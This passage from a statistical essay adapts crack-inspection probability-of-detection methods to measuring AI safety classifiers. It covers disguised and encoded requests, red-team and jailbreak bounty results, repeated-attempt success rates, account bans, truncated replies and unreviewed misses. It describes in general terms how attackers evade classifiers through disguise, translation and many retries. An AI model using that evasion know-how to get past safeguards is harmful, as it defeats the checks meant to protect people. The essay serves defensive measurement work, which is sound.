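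It is hard to change the disguise without changing the severity. When Waibl and colleagues paraphrased harmful responses to remove the generating model's verbal habits, the paraphrasing tended to remove hedges too, which could make a response more harmful. They also translated 720 requests into languages with little training data, and 74 failed the quality check even after five attempts. The requests that passed may have been easier to translate, and perhaps easier to classify. A tester who rewrites or translates an output should therefore have people grade the new version too.

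There is little direct evidence on how language affects detection, because *Lost in Localization* reports F1 scores, which combine misses with false alarms. There is even less evidence here on conversation length. BELLS used single messages, so it can't show how a classifier handles a dangerous answer that emerges over twenty fairly mild turns. A tester would have to decide whether to grade each turn or the whole conversation before plotting a curve.

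### When the mixture changes

Suppose a classifier catches 98% of plain requests and 60% of disguised ones, all at the same severity. In a test where 10% of requests are disguised, its detection rate is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%.

If half the harmful requests in real use are disguised, the rate falls to

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% = 79%.

The share of harmful requests that the classifier misses has risen from 5.8% to 21%, although neither the classifier nor the severity of the requests has changed. A larger test on the original mixture wouldn't have revealed this problem. With 1,000 independent requests, the 95% lower bound on detection would be about 93%, but that bound applies only to the original mixture, which the classifier will never receive in use. Detection drops below 90% once disguised requests make up more than about 21% of the total.

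Mixtures can also make detection appear to depend on severity when it doesn't. Suppose the same classifier detects 98% of plain requests and 60% of disguised ones at every severity grade. If half of the mild requests in the test are disguised but only a tenth of the extreme ones are, detection appears to rise from 79% to 94% as severity increases. If people disguise extreme requests more often, as they have good reason to do, the curve slopes downward instead. A tester who sees either pattern should check the share of disguised requests at each grade before concluding anything about severity.

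Publishing the two rates separately solves part of the problem, because readers can use their own estimate of the mixture. That estimate is hard to make because the disguised requests a classifier misses are the ones least likely to appear in a company's records.

### Adding variables or separating the curves

The bridge researchers' solution, adding another variable to the equation, carries over easily. Let *d* be 1 for a disguised request and 0 for a plain one:

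ln[POD / (1 − POD)] = b0 + b1·*a* + b2·*d*

Detection rates of 98% and 60% differ by 3.49 on the logit scale, so b2 is −3.49. If b1 were 1.375 per severity level, as in the curve fitted to MD-Judge, disguising a request would have the same effect as lowering its severity by about 2.5 levels. The report would give separate a90 values for plain and disguised requests.

This equation assumes that disguise has the same effect on the logit at every severity. Adding a term b3·*a*·*d* removes that assumption but requires estimating another constant. *Multivariate probability of detection modeling including categorical variables and higher-order response models* (Knott, Schubert Kabban and Aldrin, 2025) explains how to turn models with several variables and interactions of this kind into POD curves when the inspection records a continuous signal. Classifier scores are continuous signals, although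 the paper demonstrates the method on simulated inspection data.

Each additional variable makes the test larger. Four severity levels, 11 topics, five languages and 14 forms of request (plain, plus the 13 disguises in *BELLS-O*) make 3,080 combinations, and testing 29 outputs in each would take 89,320 in total. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* accepts that no trial can include every combination, and advises engineers to choose the variables carefully. As a result, some inspections in the field will go better than the trial and some will go worse.

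A regression needs far fewer outputs than a test of every combination because it assumes that an effect measured in some combinations also holds in others. For example, it may assume that Base64 makes weapons requests and fraud requests harder to catch by the same amount. This is plausible for an encoding that the classifier can't decode at all, but much less plausible for role-play.

Fitting a separate curve to each group avoids such assumptions but leaves less data for each curve. Kompanets and colleagues sorted their photographs into four ranges of resolution and fitted a curve to each. To get at least 60 photographs in each range, they had to add two shrunken copies of every photograph, which added no new cracks. The four curves had a slightly lower mean squared error than the single equation (0.097 compared with 0.101) but needed eight constants instead of three, so the researchers kept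 the single equation.

Separate curves make more sense when the groups differ in kind, as plain and encoded requests do. A cautious developer might then publish the worst curve as the headline result. This is reasonable with two or three large groups, but with 50 small ones, the worst a90/95 will probably come from a group that was very small or did badly by chance, and the report will understate the classifier's performance.

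### Bounding detection for the hard cases

Unlike both remedies, quantile POD doesn't require the tester to know what makes a request hard. It reports detection for the harder cases at each size instead of the average over all cases. Xia and colleagues trace it to 2014 work by Li and others, who argued that engineers should report detection this way where safety is at stake. The X-ray study recommends quantile POD as future work and doesn't calculate it, but its estimates are enough to calculate a rough version.

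The SD of the three random effects together is √(14.85² + 4.12² + 0.78²), or 15.43 microns. A combination of crack and inspector at the boundary of the hardest 5% has a limit 1.645 of these SDs above average. Its curve is

POD(*x*) = Φ((*x* − 33.41 − 1.645 × 15.43) / 2.09),

which reaches 90% at 61 microns. At that depth, 95% of the combinations have at least a 90% chance of detection. Replacing 1.645 with 2.326 gives the depth for 99% of combinations, which is 72 microns. The average a90 was 53, and the figure for a typical crack and inspector was 36. None of these numbers includes a margin for the limited size of the trial, so an a90/95 would be larger in each case.

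Quantile POD is also less sensitive to the mixture. In the example with plain and disguised requests, the detection rate at the boundary of the hardest 5% stays at 60% as the share of disguised requests rises from 10% to 50%, while the average falls from 94% to 79%. This is true only if the test contains enough hard cases. If disguised requests made up 3% of the test, the boundary of the hardest 5% would fall among the plain requests, and the reported rate would be 98%.

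The tester needs several versions of many different requests, because a single result from each can't distinguish a request that the classifier always misses from one that it misses half the time. The calculation also depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. The hardest 1% of 105 cracks is a single crack, so the figure of 72 microns rests almost entirely on the assumption that crack effects are normally distributed. The effects of requests may not be normally distributed, because a classifier that can't read Base64, for example, will miss a whole cluster of requests together.

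For this reason, a developer would do better to use quantile POD alongside separate results for the disguises and languages already known to make detection harder. Even then, "the hardest 5%" refers only to the requests the tester sampled, and someone trying to defeat the classifier won't choose requests at random.

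## Adversarial tests and attackers who adapt

A person who wants a harmful answer can reword a blocked request and try again for as long as time and money allow. Cracks in metal don't adapt to inspection in this way. Attackers' ability to adapt limits what we can conclude from any classifier's detection curve.

### What a confidence bound covers

The 95% in a90/95 allows for sampling error, the chance that the tester drew unusually easy targets from a fixed population, but not for changes to that population after the test. A classifier's misses can cause such changes. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful outputs in a test, and users then share the requests that got past it. If half of next month's harmful requests are copies of those, and the classifier misses every copy, its detection rate falls to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 0%, or 45%.

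Developers change their classifiers too, so a published curve needs at least a date and a classifier version. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic's new classifier blocks one known jailbreak, or method of getting past a model's safeguards, "in over 99% of cases." That figure describes a known attack after the fix, so it provides little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

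In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested low-compute classifiers on fixed collections of prompts, including some that people had written to attack other systems. They caution that the classifiers might do worse against people attacking them directly.

### Paying people to break a classifier

Direct attacks of this kind are called red teaming. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype that screened an Anthropic model's prompts and replies for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90%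 interval 3,242 to 7,417).

An automated grader compared each answer with a rubric based on answers from a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the average for unguarded answers. None of the 113 reports had successful answers to all ten questions, though nine had more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five successful answers, and the best tester succeeded on six questions across all their reports.

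The number of successful reports ranged from four for the hardest question to more than 30 for the easiest. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading, so their answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same work, gives the results of a public challenge that February. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal. Testers had two advantages over real attackers. A grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifier unchanged all week.

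The successor study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), compares four systems and counts "high-risk vulnerabilities," meaning attacks that draw answers scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
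| Classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Four attacks on the previous generation produced answers to all eight questions that met the half-score standard, as did one attack on the second system. No attack on the production system did so in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in the production system, and it took them 30 hours.

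The production system did best, but the evidence that it is better than the previous generation is weaker than the table suggests. It had one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, so the 95% interval for its rate is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the previous generation's rate. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the newer one would do at least this well about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through the series.

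The rate of 0.0051 per thousand isn't a miss rate either, because the queries include all the testers' trial and error, and each vulnerability is a method an attacker could reuse.

The result also depends on who is attacking. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces them against the best-defended systems.

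### Twenty-two attempts

If a classifier detects each attempt with a probability of 90%, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it catches all of 22 attempts is 0.9^22, or 9.8%. An attacker who makes 22 attempts therefore has about a 90% chance of getting at least one through. For the same chance, the attacker needs 230 attempts if the detection probability is 99%, and 2,302 if it is 99.9%. Someone making the attempts by hand might give up well before then, but an attacker can use a script to make them all automatically.

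Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some requests are harder to get past the safeguards than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of success per attempt, θ, drawn from a beta distribution with constants α and β. The chance that *N* attempts at a randomly chosen request all fail is

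E[(1 − θ)^*N*] = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + *N*) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + *N*)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For large *N*, this falls in proportion to *N*^(−α). Setting α = 0.4 and β = 3.6 keeps the average chance of success at 10% but spreads it unevenly across requests:

| Attempts | At least one success, if all requests are alike | At least one success, if requests vary |
|---|---|---|
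| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 22 | 90% | 56% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The attacker now needs about 1,040 attempts, instead of 22, for a 90% chance of success on a random request. This makes short tests misleading, because a request that failed 100 times may still succeed on the 800th attempt. Feng and colleagues studied language models without a separate classifier, using 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000. In one case, extrapolating each request's observed success rate predicted 77%, their method predicted 89%, and the actual figure was 93%. Across all twelve combinations of attack, model and grader, the average error was 12.0 percentage points for simple extrapolation and 1.7 for their method. The fitted constants apply only to the requests and conditions tested.

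The beta model still assumes that attackers learn nothing between attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the model predicts, and one who submits near-copies will succeed less often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends deciding before the test which numbers of attempts to report success rates for, so that nobody can pick a flattering number afterward.

Grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered 50 unchanged requests 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one answer graded harmful was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the automated grader, and about 42% on manual inspection. A grader that wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful has a 63% chance of making that mistake at least once in 100 harmless answers.

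### Closing the account

A provider can also close accounts that are flagged repeatedly. If it closes an account at the third flag, and the classifier detects each attempt independently with 90% probability, an attacker has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting something through before the ban. The attacker would need eight accounts for a 90% chance of at least one success. With the same classifier and no bans, 22 messages from one account would be enough.

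How much this helps depends on how hard it is to open a new account and whether the attacker triggers the classifier at all. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A strict limit will also lock out some users whom the classifier flags by mistake.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) is evidence that providers catch misuse at the account level. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud to biological misuse. But nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because the report doesn't include the operations that Anthropic missed.

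### Whether to publish a curve anyway

A curve from a fixed test can still reveal that a classifier catches mild harm but misses extreme harm, which an overall detection rate does not show. Readers can also use it to compare classifiers tested on the same outputs. Bad results are more trustworthy than good ones, because a classifier that misses many extreme outputs in the test is unlikely to do better against attackers, who can reuse the kinds of request that worked there.

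Readers may take a printed a90/95 as a guarantee, especially if they know that aircraft engineers schedule inspections around one. They could read "90% detection at grade 7, with 95% confidence" without realizing that a determined person might get past the classifier in an afternoon. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

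Comparisons between classifiers can also mislead, because their ranking could reverse as attackers try harder. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two attacks in one test, where the attack that was less successful on the first attempt was more successful by the fifteenth. A developer who can report only one number should probably not choose an a90/95 from a fixed test.

### Detection at a stated effort

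A middle course is to state how much effort the attacker made. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. Red-team members try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots each member's results as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. Members keep their accounts during the main trial, but each time one would have been banned, the developer adds to their total the time it takes to get a new account, as measured by a second team.

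The developer then works out how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and could get them from an unguarded model in 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 45 days, the attacker's chance of causing harm after 75 days is the same as it would have been after 30 days without them. Many people would give up sooner. Clymer and colleagues call the numbers in such a model highly uncertain, and say the argument is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm.

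Their curve has no severity axis, but adding one is fairly simple. Let *R*(*a*, *t*) be the probability that a tester who spends *t* hours fails to get any output of severity *a* past the classifier. One possible model is

ln[*R* / (1 − *R*)] = b0 + b1·*a* − b2·ln *t*,

so the severity at which 90% of testers fail is

a90(*t*) = (ln 9 − b0 + b2·ln *t*) / b1.

With invented constants of b0 = −1, b1 = 0.8 and b2 = 0.7 on a ten-grade scale, a90 is grade 4 after one hour, grade 6 after ten hours and grade 8 after 100. After 1,000 hours it is just above grade 10, so the classifier no longer stops 90% of testers at any grade. A set of a90 values for different durations is much harder to mistake for a guarantee than a single a90. The model assumes that the grades are evenly spaced. A cautious tester could avoid this assumption by reporting a separate bound for each grade.

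Existing trials provide only isolated points on such a curve. None of the prototype's 183 active testers found a universal jailbreak, after spending an average of about 26 hours each. If they were a random sample of attackers, at most 1.6% of attackers would succeed with that much effort, at 95% confidence. In the public challenge, 339 people spent an average of 11 hours each and one succeeded. By the same reasoning, the upper bound there is 1.4%.

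These figures are reassuring only if attackers don't share their methods. If each of 339 people has a 1-in-339 chance of success, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, and that person can publish the method. A report should therefore state both the hours one attacker spends and the total hours spent by everyone whose discoveries that attacker could copy.

Red teams already measure effort in hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The research group FAR.AI's *State of Jailbreaks* gives a range of about 30 minutes to five hours for different providers' latest models. These times would be more useful with a severity grade for each output obtained.

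A full curve would need the time each tester took to get a first undetected output at each severity. People would have to grade severity independently of the classifier. The curve would also need records of the testers' skill, tools and lost accounts. The eight or ten questions used in the Constitutional Classifiers trials are too few for such a curve, and they all concern the same family of weapons.

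The amount of testing needed may be manageable. Demonstrating that 90% of testers fail at one severity level takes at least 29 testers, none of whom succeed. Testing four levels, with different people at each so that nobody can reuse a trick from another level, would take 116 testers. At 30 hours each, that is 3,480 hours, less than the estimated 4,720 hours that testers spent on the prototype. If testers gave up after 30 hours, the results would show only that they need more than 30 hours to succeed.

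## Censored scores, stopped outputs and unreviewed misses

Statisticians call a result such as "more than 30 hours" *right-censored*, meaning that the true value lies above a known limit. A *left-censored* value lies below a known limit, and an *interval-censored* value lies between two. The term is unrelated to blocking text. Crack inspectors routinely deal with censored measurements, and some of their methods also work for results missing from classifier tests.

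### Fitting a curve to signal strength

Many inspections record how strong a signal each crack produces, as well as whether the inspector found it. Engineers write the signal as *â* ("a-hat") and usually model it as a straight line with random scatter:

*â* = β0 + β1·*a* + ε

Here ε is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and an SD of τ. Analysts often use the logarithm of the size, the signal or both. The inspection reports a crack if the signal exceeds a decision threshold *T*, so

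POD(*a*) = Pr(*â* > *T*) = Φ((β0 + β1·*a* − *T*) / τ).

This is a probit curve with μ = (*T* − β0)/β1 and σ = τ/β1. In a hypothetical inspection, β0 is 0, the signal rises by 25 units per millimeter, τ is 20 and the threshold is 100. The line crosses the threshold at 4 mm, where the probability of detection is 50%. Since σ is 0.8 mm, a90 is 4 + 1.282 × 0.8, or 5.03 mm. To get a90/95, the Department of Defense handbook uses the delta method, a straight-line approximation, to convert the uncertainty in the line's constants into uncertainty in μ and σ.

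No instrument can measure every signal. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for â Versus a Data* (2021) defines a noise threshold, below which a signal is indistinguishable from noise, and a saturation threshold, the largest signal that the system can record. A signal below the noise threshold is left-censored, and one above the saturation threshold is right-censored. If these thresholds are 40 and 200 in the invented inspection, the contributions to the likelihood are as follows, with φ as the normal density:

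| Result | Contribution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signal measured as *y* | φ((*y* − β0 − β1·*a*)/τ) / τ | 5 mm crack, signal of 130: 0.019 |
| Signal below 40 | Φ((40 − β0 − β1·*a*)/τ) | 2 mm crack: 0.31 |
| Signal of 200 or more | 1 − Φ((200 − β0 − β1·*a*)/τ) | 7 mm crack: 0.11 |

The analyst then fits the constants by maximum likelihood, as with hits and misses.

Dropping the cracks whose signals disappeared into the noise biases the fitted line. The 2 mm cracks in the example give an average signal of 50, but those with signals above 40 average 60, so keeping only those would overstate the detection of small cracks. Recording every saturated signal as exactly 200 pulls the line down at the large-crack end. ASTM requires maximum likelihood whenever there are censored signals, and warns that no continuous POD curve can be fitted if every signal is below the noise threshold or above saturation.

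An analyst can also censor signals deliberately. In one example from a Department of Defense handbook, the signals stop following a straight line above 1,300 units. The decision threshold is 200, so cracks with signals this strong are almost certain to be found, and their exact strengths add nothing to the POD estimate. The handbook therefore treats each of these signals as "more than 1,300," which keeps them from distorting the fitted line.

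Researchers use the same likelihood in other fields. *Adapting censored regression methods to adjust for the limit of detection* (2016) applies it to protein measurements. *The Bayesian Gaussian Process Latent Variable Model for Spatio-Temporal Stream Networks* (2026) applies it to concentrations in streams and traces such models to work by Tobin in 1958. In *Statistical Modeling and Estimation of Censored Pathloss Data* (2015), the measurement is how much a radio signal weakens on its way to the receiver. A signal too faint to measure gives a right-censored value, because the loss is above a known limit.

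Noise alone can also trigger a detection. In a model that Tian and colleagues describe, the recorded signal is the larger of the crack's own signal and the noise, so the inspection misses a crack only if both are below the threshold. If noise alone exceeds the threshold 5% of the time, a crack whose own signal would exceed it half the time has a detection probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.95, or 52.5%. The curve never falls below 5%, even for the smallest cracks.

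The main advantage of signals is that they contain more information than hits and misses. The Department of Defense recommends at least 40 targets for a trial that records signals and at least 60 for one that records only hits and misses. Signals also help when hits and misses separate completely, because the signal strengths on either side of the gap still determine a line.

### Hits and misses as censored sizes

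A hit or a miss is itself a censored measurement. Let *Y* again be the smallest crack that a particular inspection would have detected. If the inspector finds a 4 mm crack, *Y* is 4 mm or less, so it is left-censored. If the inspector misses the crack, *Y* is more than 4 mm, so it is right-censored. When *Y* is normal with mean μ and SD σ, the contributions are

hit: Φ((*a* − μ)/σ)  miss: 1 − Φ((*a* − μ)/σ).

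These are the same factors, *p* and 1 − *p*, as in a hit/miss regression with a probit link. A hit/miss trial needs more targets because it never measures *Y* directly.

Interval censoring arises when a fixed sensor checks a growing crack at intervals. If the sensor gives no alarm at 5.0 mm but gives one at 5.3 mm, *Y* lies between the two, and the contribution to the likelihood is Φ((5.3 − μ)/σ) − Φ((5.0 − μ)/σ). *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* favors recording 5.3 mm, the length at the first alarm, because periodic monitoring would find the crack at that length. A classifier that passes the level 2 version of a response and flags the level 3 version also gives an interval-censored result.

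In a small trial, the a90/95 can depend heavily on the assumed distribution of *Y*. The same paper analyzes ten cracks monitored by vacuum sensors. The a90/95 was 3.0 mm assuming *Y* was normal and 4.5 mm assuming it followed a Fréchet distribution, which has a longer upper tail. Both distributions fitted the data acceptably. When neither the data nor the physics can determine which distribution is right, the paper calls it reasonable to use the one with the largest a90/95.

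A regression on all the signals from those ten cracks gave a much smaller a90/95 of 2.4 mm, but its lower confidence bound peaked at 99% near 3.1 mm and then began to fall. The slopes varied so much between cracks that, under the fitted model, about 1.7% of cracks would give weaker signals as they grew. That share could be much larger with a classifier.

### Whether a classifier's score can serve as the signal

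Most harmful-output classifiers produce a score, and reducing it to a hit or a miss discards information. ASTM allows the signal method, which uses the score itself, only if the signal is continuous and has a linear relationship with size, with normal scatter of constant width. A raw score between 0 and 1 can't meet these conditions because its scatter narrows near either end. Taking the logit helps, since it turns 0.9 into 2.2, 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9. The tester should save the scores unrounded, because a score printed as 1.00 could be anything from 0.995 up, which makes its logit right-censored at 5.3.

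The relationship with severity is the harder condition to meet. Yin and colleagues found that the probability three classifiers gave to the word "unsafe" for harmful responses in BingoGuardTest was only weakly related to severity. For MD-Judge and LlamaGuard3, the average probability didn't rise steadily with severity level. BingoGuard-8B's average rose more steadily, but it was above 0.9 at every level, as was LlamaGuard3's.

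The scores also ranked individual responses poorly. LlamaGuard3's probabilities put responses in a different order from their severity for 56 of the 279 queries with more than one response. MD-Judge's did so for 70 and BingoGuard-8B's for 80, even though BingoGuard-8B's average probabilities followed severity best.

Yin and colleagues again suspect that the training is the cause, because it used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe." A classifier trained this way learns to estimate how likely a response is to be harmful, not how harmful it is. A mild but obvious insult should therefore get a score near 1.

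A weak relationship also makes a90 very unstable. Suppose that the logit of the score averages 2.4 + 0.1 × level, with an SD of 2, and the classifier flags anything above a logit of 0. Then

a90 = (0 − 2.4 + 1.282 × 2) / 0.1 = 1.6.

If the intercept were 2.2 instead of 2.4, a90 would be 3.6. This small change in the average score, well within the scatter, would move a90 by two levels on a four-level scale. Detection would barely change, since it is close to 90% at every level with either intercept.

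LlamaGuard3's averages above 0.9 probably cover only the responses it flagged. It flagged only 10.2% of level 1 responses. If it flags a response when "unsafe" is more likely than "safe," its average over all level 1 responses can't exceed 0.102 × 1 + 0.898 × 0.5, or 0.55. Leaving out the unflagged responses would be the same mistake as dropping cracks whose signals disappeared into the noise. It would remove low scores, mostly from the mild levels, and make the scores look less related to severity than they are.

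A predicted severity level might be a better signal than the probability of "unsafe." Yin and colleagues also trained BingoGuard-8B to predict the level, and it averaged an F1 of 78.4%, compared with 54.3% for GPT-4o given five examples. The predicted levels are still ordinal, and the model learned them from the same rubric the graders used, so it might do worse on harms graded by someone else.

The simplest check is to plot the scores of all harmful outputs, including those the classifier passed, against grades that people assigned independently. If the points don't follow a reasonably straight line, it is safer to use hits and misses.

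### Replies stopped partway

A classifier that checks a reply while the model is writing it can stop the reply before its full severity is known, so severity is the censored quantity. If the reply was "serious" when the classifier stopped it, its full severity is "serious" or higher, as long as more text can't make it milder. That condition may not hold, because BingoGuardTest's rubric lowers the level of a response that warns against the harm, and a warning might come at the end.

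The likelihood can allow for every severity that the full reply might have had. If *v* is the severity visible when the classifier stopped the reply, the contribution is

∫ POD(*a*)·*g*(*a*) d*a*, with the integral running from *v* upward,

where *g*(*a*) is the distribution of full severity among replies that reach *v*, whether or not the classifier stops them. With grades, the integral becomes a sum. A reply that gets through is complete, so it contributes 1 − POD(*a*) as usual. *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data* (2007) integrates over missing values in a similar way when a telescope fails to detect a source.

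Finding *g* is difficult. Replies that got through are a poor guide because they are the ones the classifier missed. A better method is to have the model finish each stopped reply several times, in a secure setting with the classifier off, and grade the results.

Without *g*, the tester can still calculate worst-case bounds. Suppose 100 harmful replies all become at least serious:

| | Serious when stopped or finished | Extreme when stopped or finished |
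|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 60 | 30 |
| Let through | 6 | 4 |

The classifier's detection rate for extreme replies is 30/34 (88%) if none of the 60 would have become extreme, and 90/94 (96%) if all of them would have. The range for serious replies is much wider, from 0/6 (0%) to 60/66 (91%). The rate for "serious or worse" is 90% in every case, so it is the best figure to report if nobody can finish the replies.

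If finishing the 60 stopped replies shows that a third would have become extreme, the estimated detection rates are 50/54 (93%) for extreme replies and 40/46 (87%) for serious ones. All these figures still need a margin for sampling error.

If users can read replies as they appear, the 30 replies that were already extreme showed them extreme content before the classifier stopped the output. A strict tester would count these as misses, which puts the detection rate for extreme replies between 0% and 64% (60/94).

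Another approach treats each reply like a crack growing under a fixed sensor, with the visible severity as its length. All 100 replies became serious, and the classifier stopped 60 of them at that point. Another 6 ended there undetected. Of the 34 that went on to become extreme, it stopped 30. A reply therefore has a 40% × 4/34, or 4.7%, chance of still being undetected once extreme content is visible, so the classifier stops about 95% by then. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients leave a study early. It doesn't need *g*, but it assumes that the 6 replies that ended early would have been no harder to catch than the others if they had continued.

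In a trial, a tester can avoid this problem by having the model write every reply in full, grading the replies, and only then feeding them to the classifier piece by piece.

### Requests the model refused

If the model refuses a harmful request, there is no harmful output for the classifier to catch, so the refusal is neither a hit nor a miss. The Department of Defense handbook tells analysts to distinguish a missing result from a zero, and warns that the analysis may need a professional statistician if some planned inspections don't take place.

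Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests, the model refuses 900, and the classifier catches 70 of the 100 harmful replies. The classifier's detection rate is 70%. The model and classifier together stop 970 of the 1,000 requests, or 97%. Both figures are useful, but a developer who counts refusals as classifier hits will wrongly report the classifier's detection rate as 97%.

The 70% also applies only to replies to requests that this model answered. A request that the model doesn't refuse may be well disguised, and its reply may be harder than average for the classifier to recognize. If the model had answered all 1,000 requests, the classifier might have caught anywhere from 70 to 970 of the replies.

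Refusals can also leave very few replies to test at the top of the scale. If the model refuses 99% of 300 extreme requests, only three extreme replies are left. Even if the classifier catches all three, we can only say with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 37%.

One remedy is to collect replies from a model that doesn't refuse, as Yin and colleagues did for BingoGuardTest. This provides enough replies at every grade, but the classifier's miss rate on them can't simply be multiplied by the share of requests that the deployed model answers. That calculation assumes that the requests that get past the model are no harder than average for the classifier. If the classifier misses 5% of these replies and the deployed model answers 10% of requests, the calculation predicts that 5 harmful replies per 1,000 requests will get through, but in the example 30 did.

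### Misses that nobody reviewed

In deployment, people usually review the outputs that a classifier flags and ignore the rest. Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 outputs and flags 100, and reviewers find that 80 of these are harmful. They also review a random 500 of the 9,900 unflagged outputs and find 2 that are harmful. The classifier flagged 80 of the 82 harmful outputs that reviewers found, an apparent detection rate of 98%.

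That figure is much too high because the reviewers checked every flagged output but only about one in twenty of the others. Each harmful output that they found in the random sample stands for 9,900/500, or 19.8, unflagged outputs. The estimated number of misses is 39.6, and the detection rate is

80 / (80 + 39.6) = 67%.

This estimate depends on only two harmful outputs, so it is very uncertain. The exact 95% upper bound on the share of harmful outputs among the unflagged ones is about 1.25%, or 124 misses. The lower bound on detection is therefore 80/204, or about 39%. One more or one fewer harmful output in the sample would make a big difference:

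| Harmful among the 500 | Reviewed outputs alone | Weighted estimate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| 1 | 99% | 80% | 46% |
| 2 | 98% | 67% | 39% |
| 3 | 96% | 57% | 34% |

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Patients with an abnormal screening result usually get a definitive test, such as a biopsy, and most patients with a normal result don't. The bias often goes unnoticed. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found it in 54% of them. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, which concerns a test for breast cancer, the standard correction for this bias lowered the detection rate from 97% to 86%.

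The correction is unreliable when reviewers find few misses. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which about 10% received the definitive test. They randomly selected the people to test five times, favoring those with higher screening results, and corrected for the bias each time. The true AUROC was 0.750, but the five corrected values ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. Over 2,000 simulated studies, the corrected value was about right on average, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

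Testing more people helped only if it found more missed cases. When Cronin and Vickers gave 60% of people the definitive test but included almost none of the missed cases, the intervals' coverage was even worse, at 67%. They also cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% detection after correction. The study had found no missed cases, and finding one would have cut the rate to 70%.

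The correction also assumes that, among unflagged outputs with the same recorded results, reviewers are as likely to check a harmless output as a harmful one. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, recommend giving the definitive test to a random share of people with negative results. Their own prostate cancer study shows how hard this can be. Only one of the 221 men with three negative screening tests had a biopsy, so any estimate for the other 220 depends on his result. He had the biopsy because a separate computer system had spotted a lesion.

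If a company reviews unflagged outputs only after users complain, the outputs it reviews are more likely than average to be harmful, so treating them as a random sample would overestimate the number of misses. Using a second classifier to choose outputs for review could make the estimate too low if both classifiers miss the same kinds of harmful output.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more when harmful outputs are rare. If reviewers wrongly call 0.4% of harmless outputs harmful, they would find about two "misses" in 500 unflagged outputs even if the classifier had missed nothing. Several people should therefore check every apparent miss. They should also recheck some of the outputs that reviewers called harmless, because overlooking real misses makes the classifier look better than it is.

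Plotting a curve over severity divides the same few misses among several grades. The analyst can count each harmful output from the random sample as 19.8 misses at its grade, but must specify in the software that this figure is a sampling weight. If the software treats each output as 19.8 separate observations, the confidence bounds will be far too narrow.

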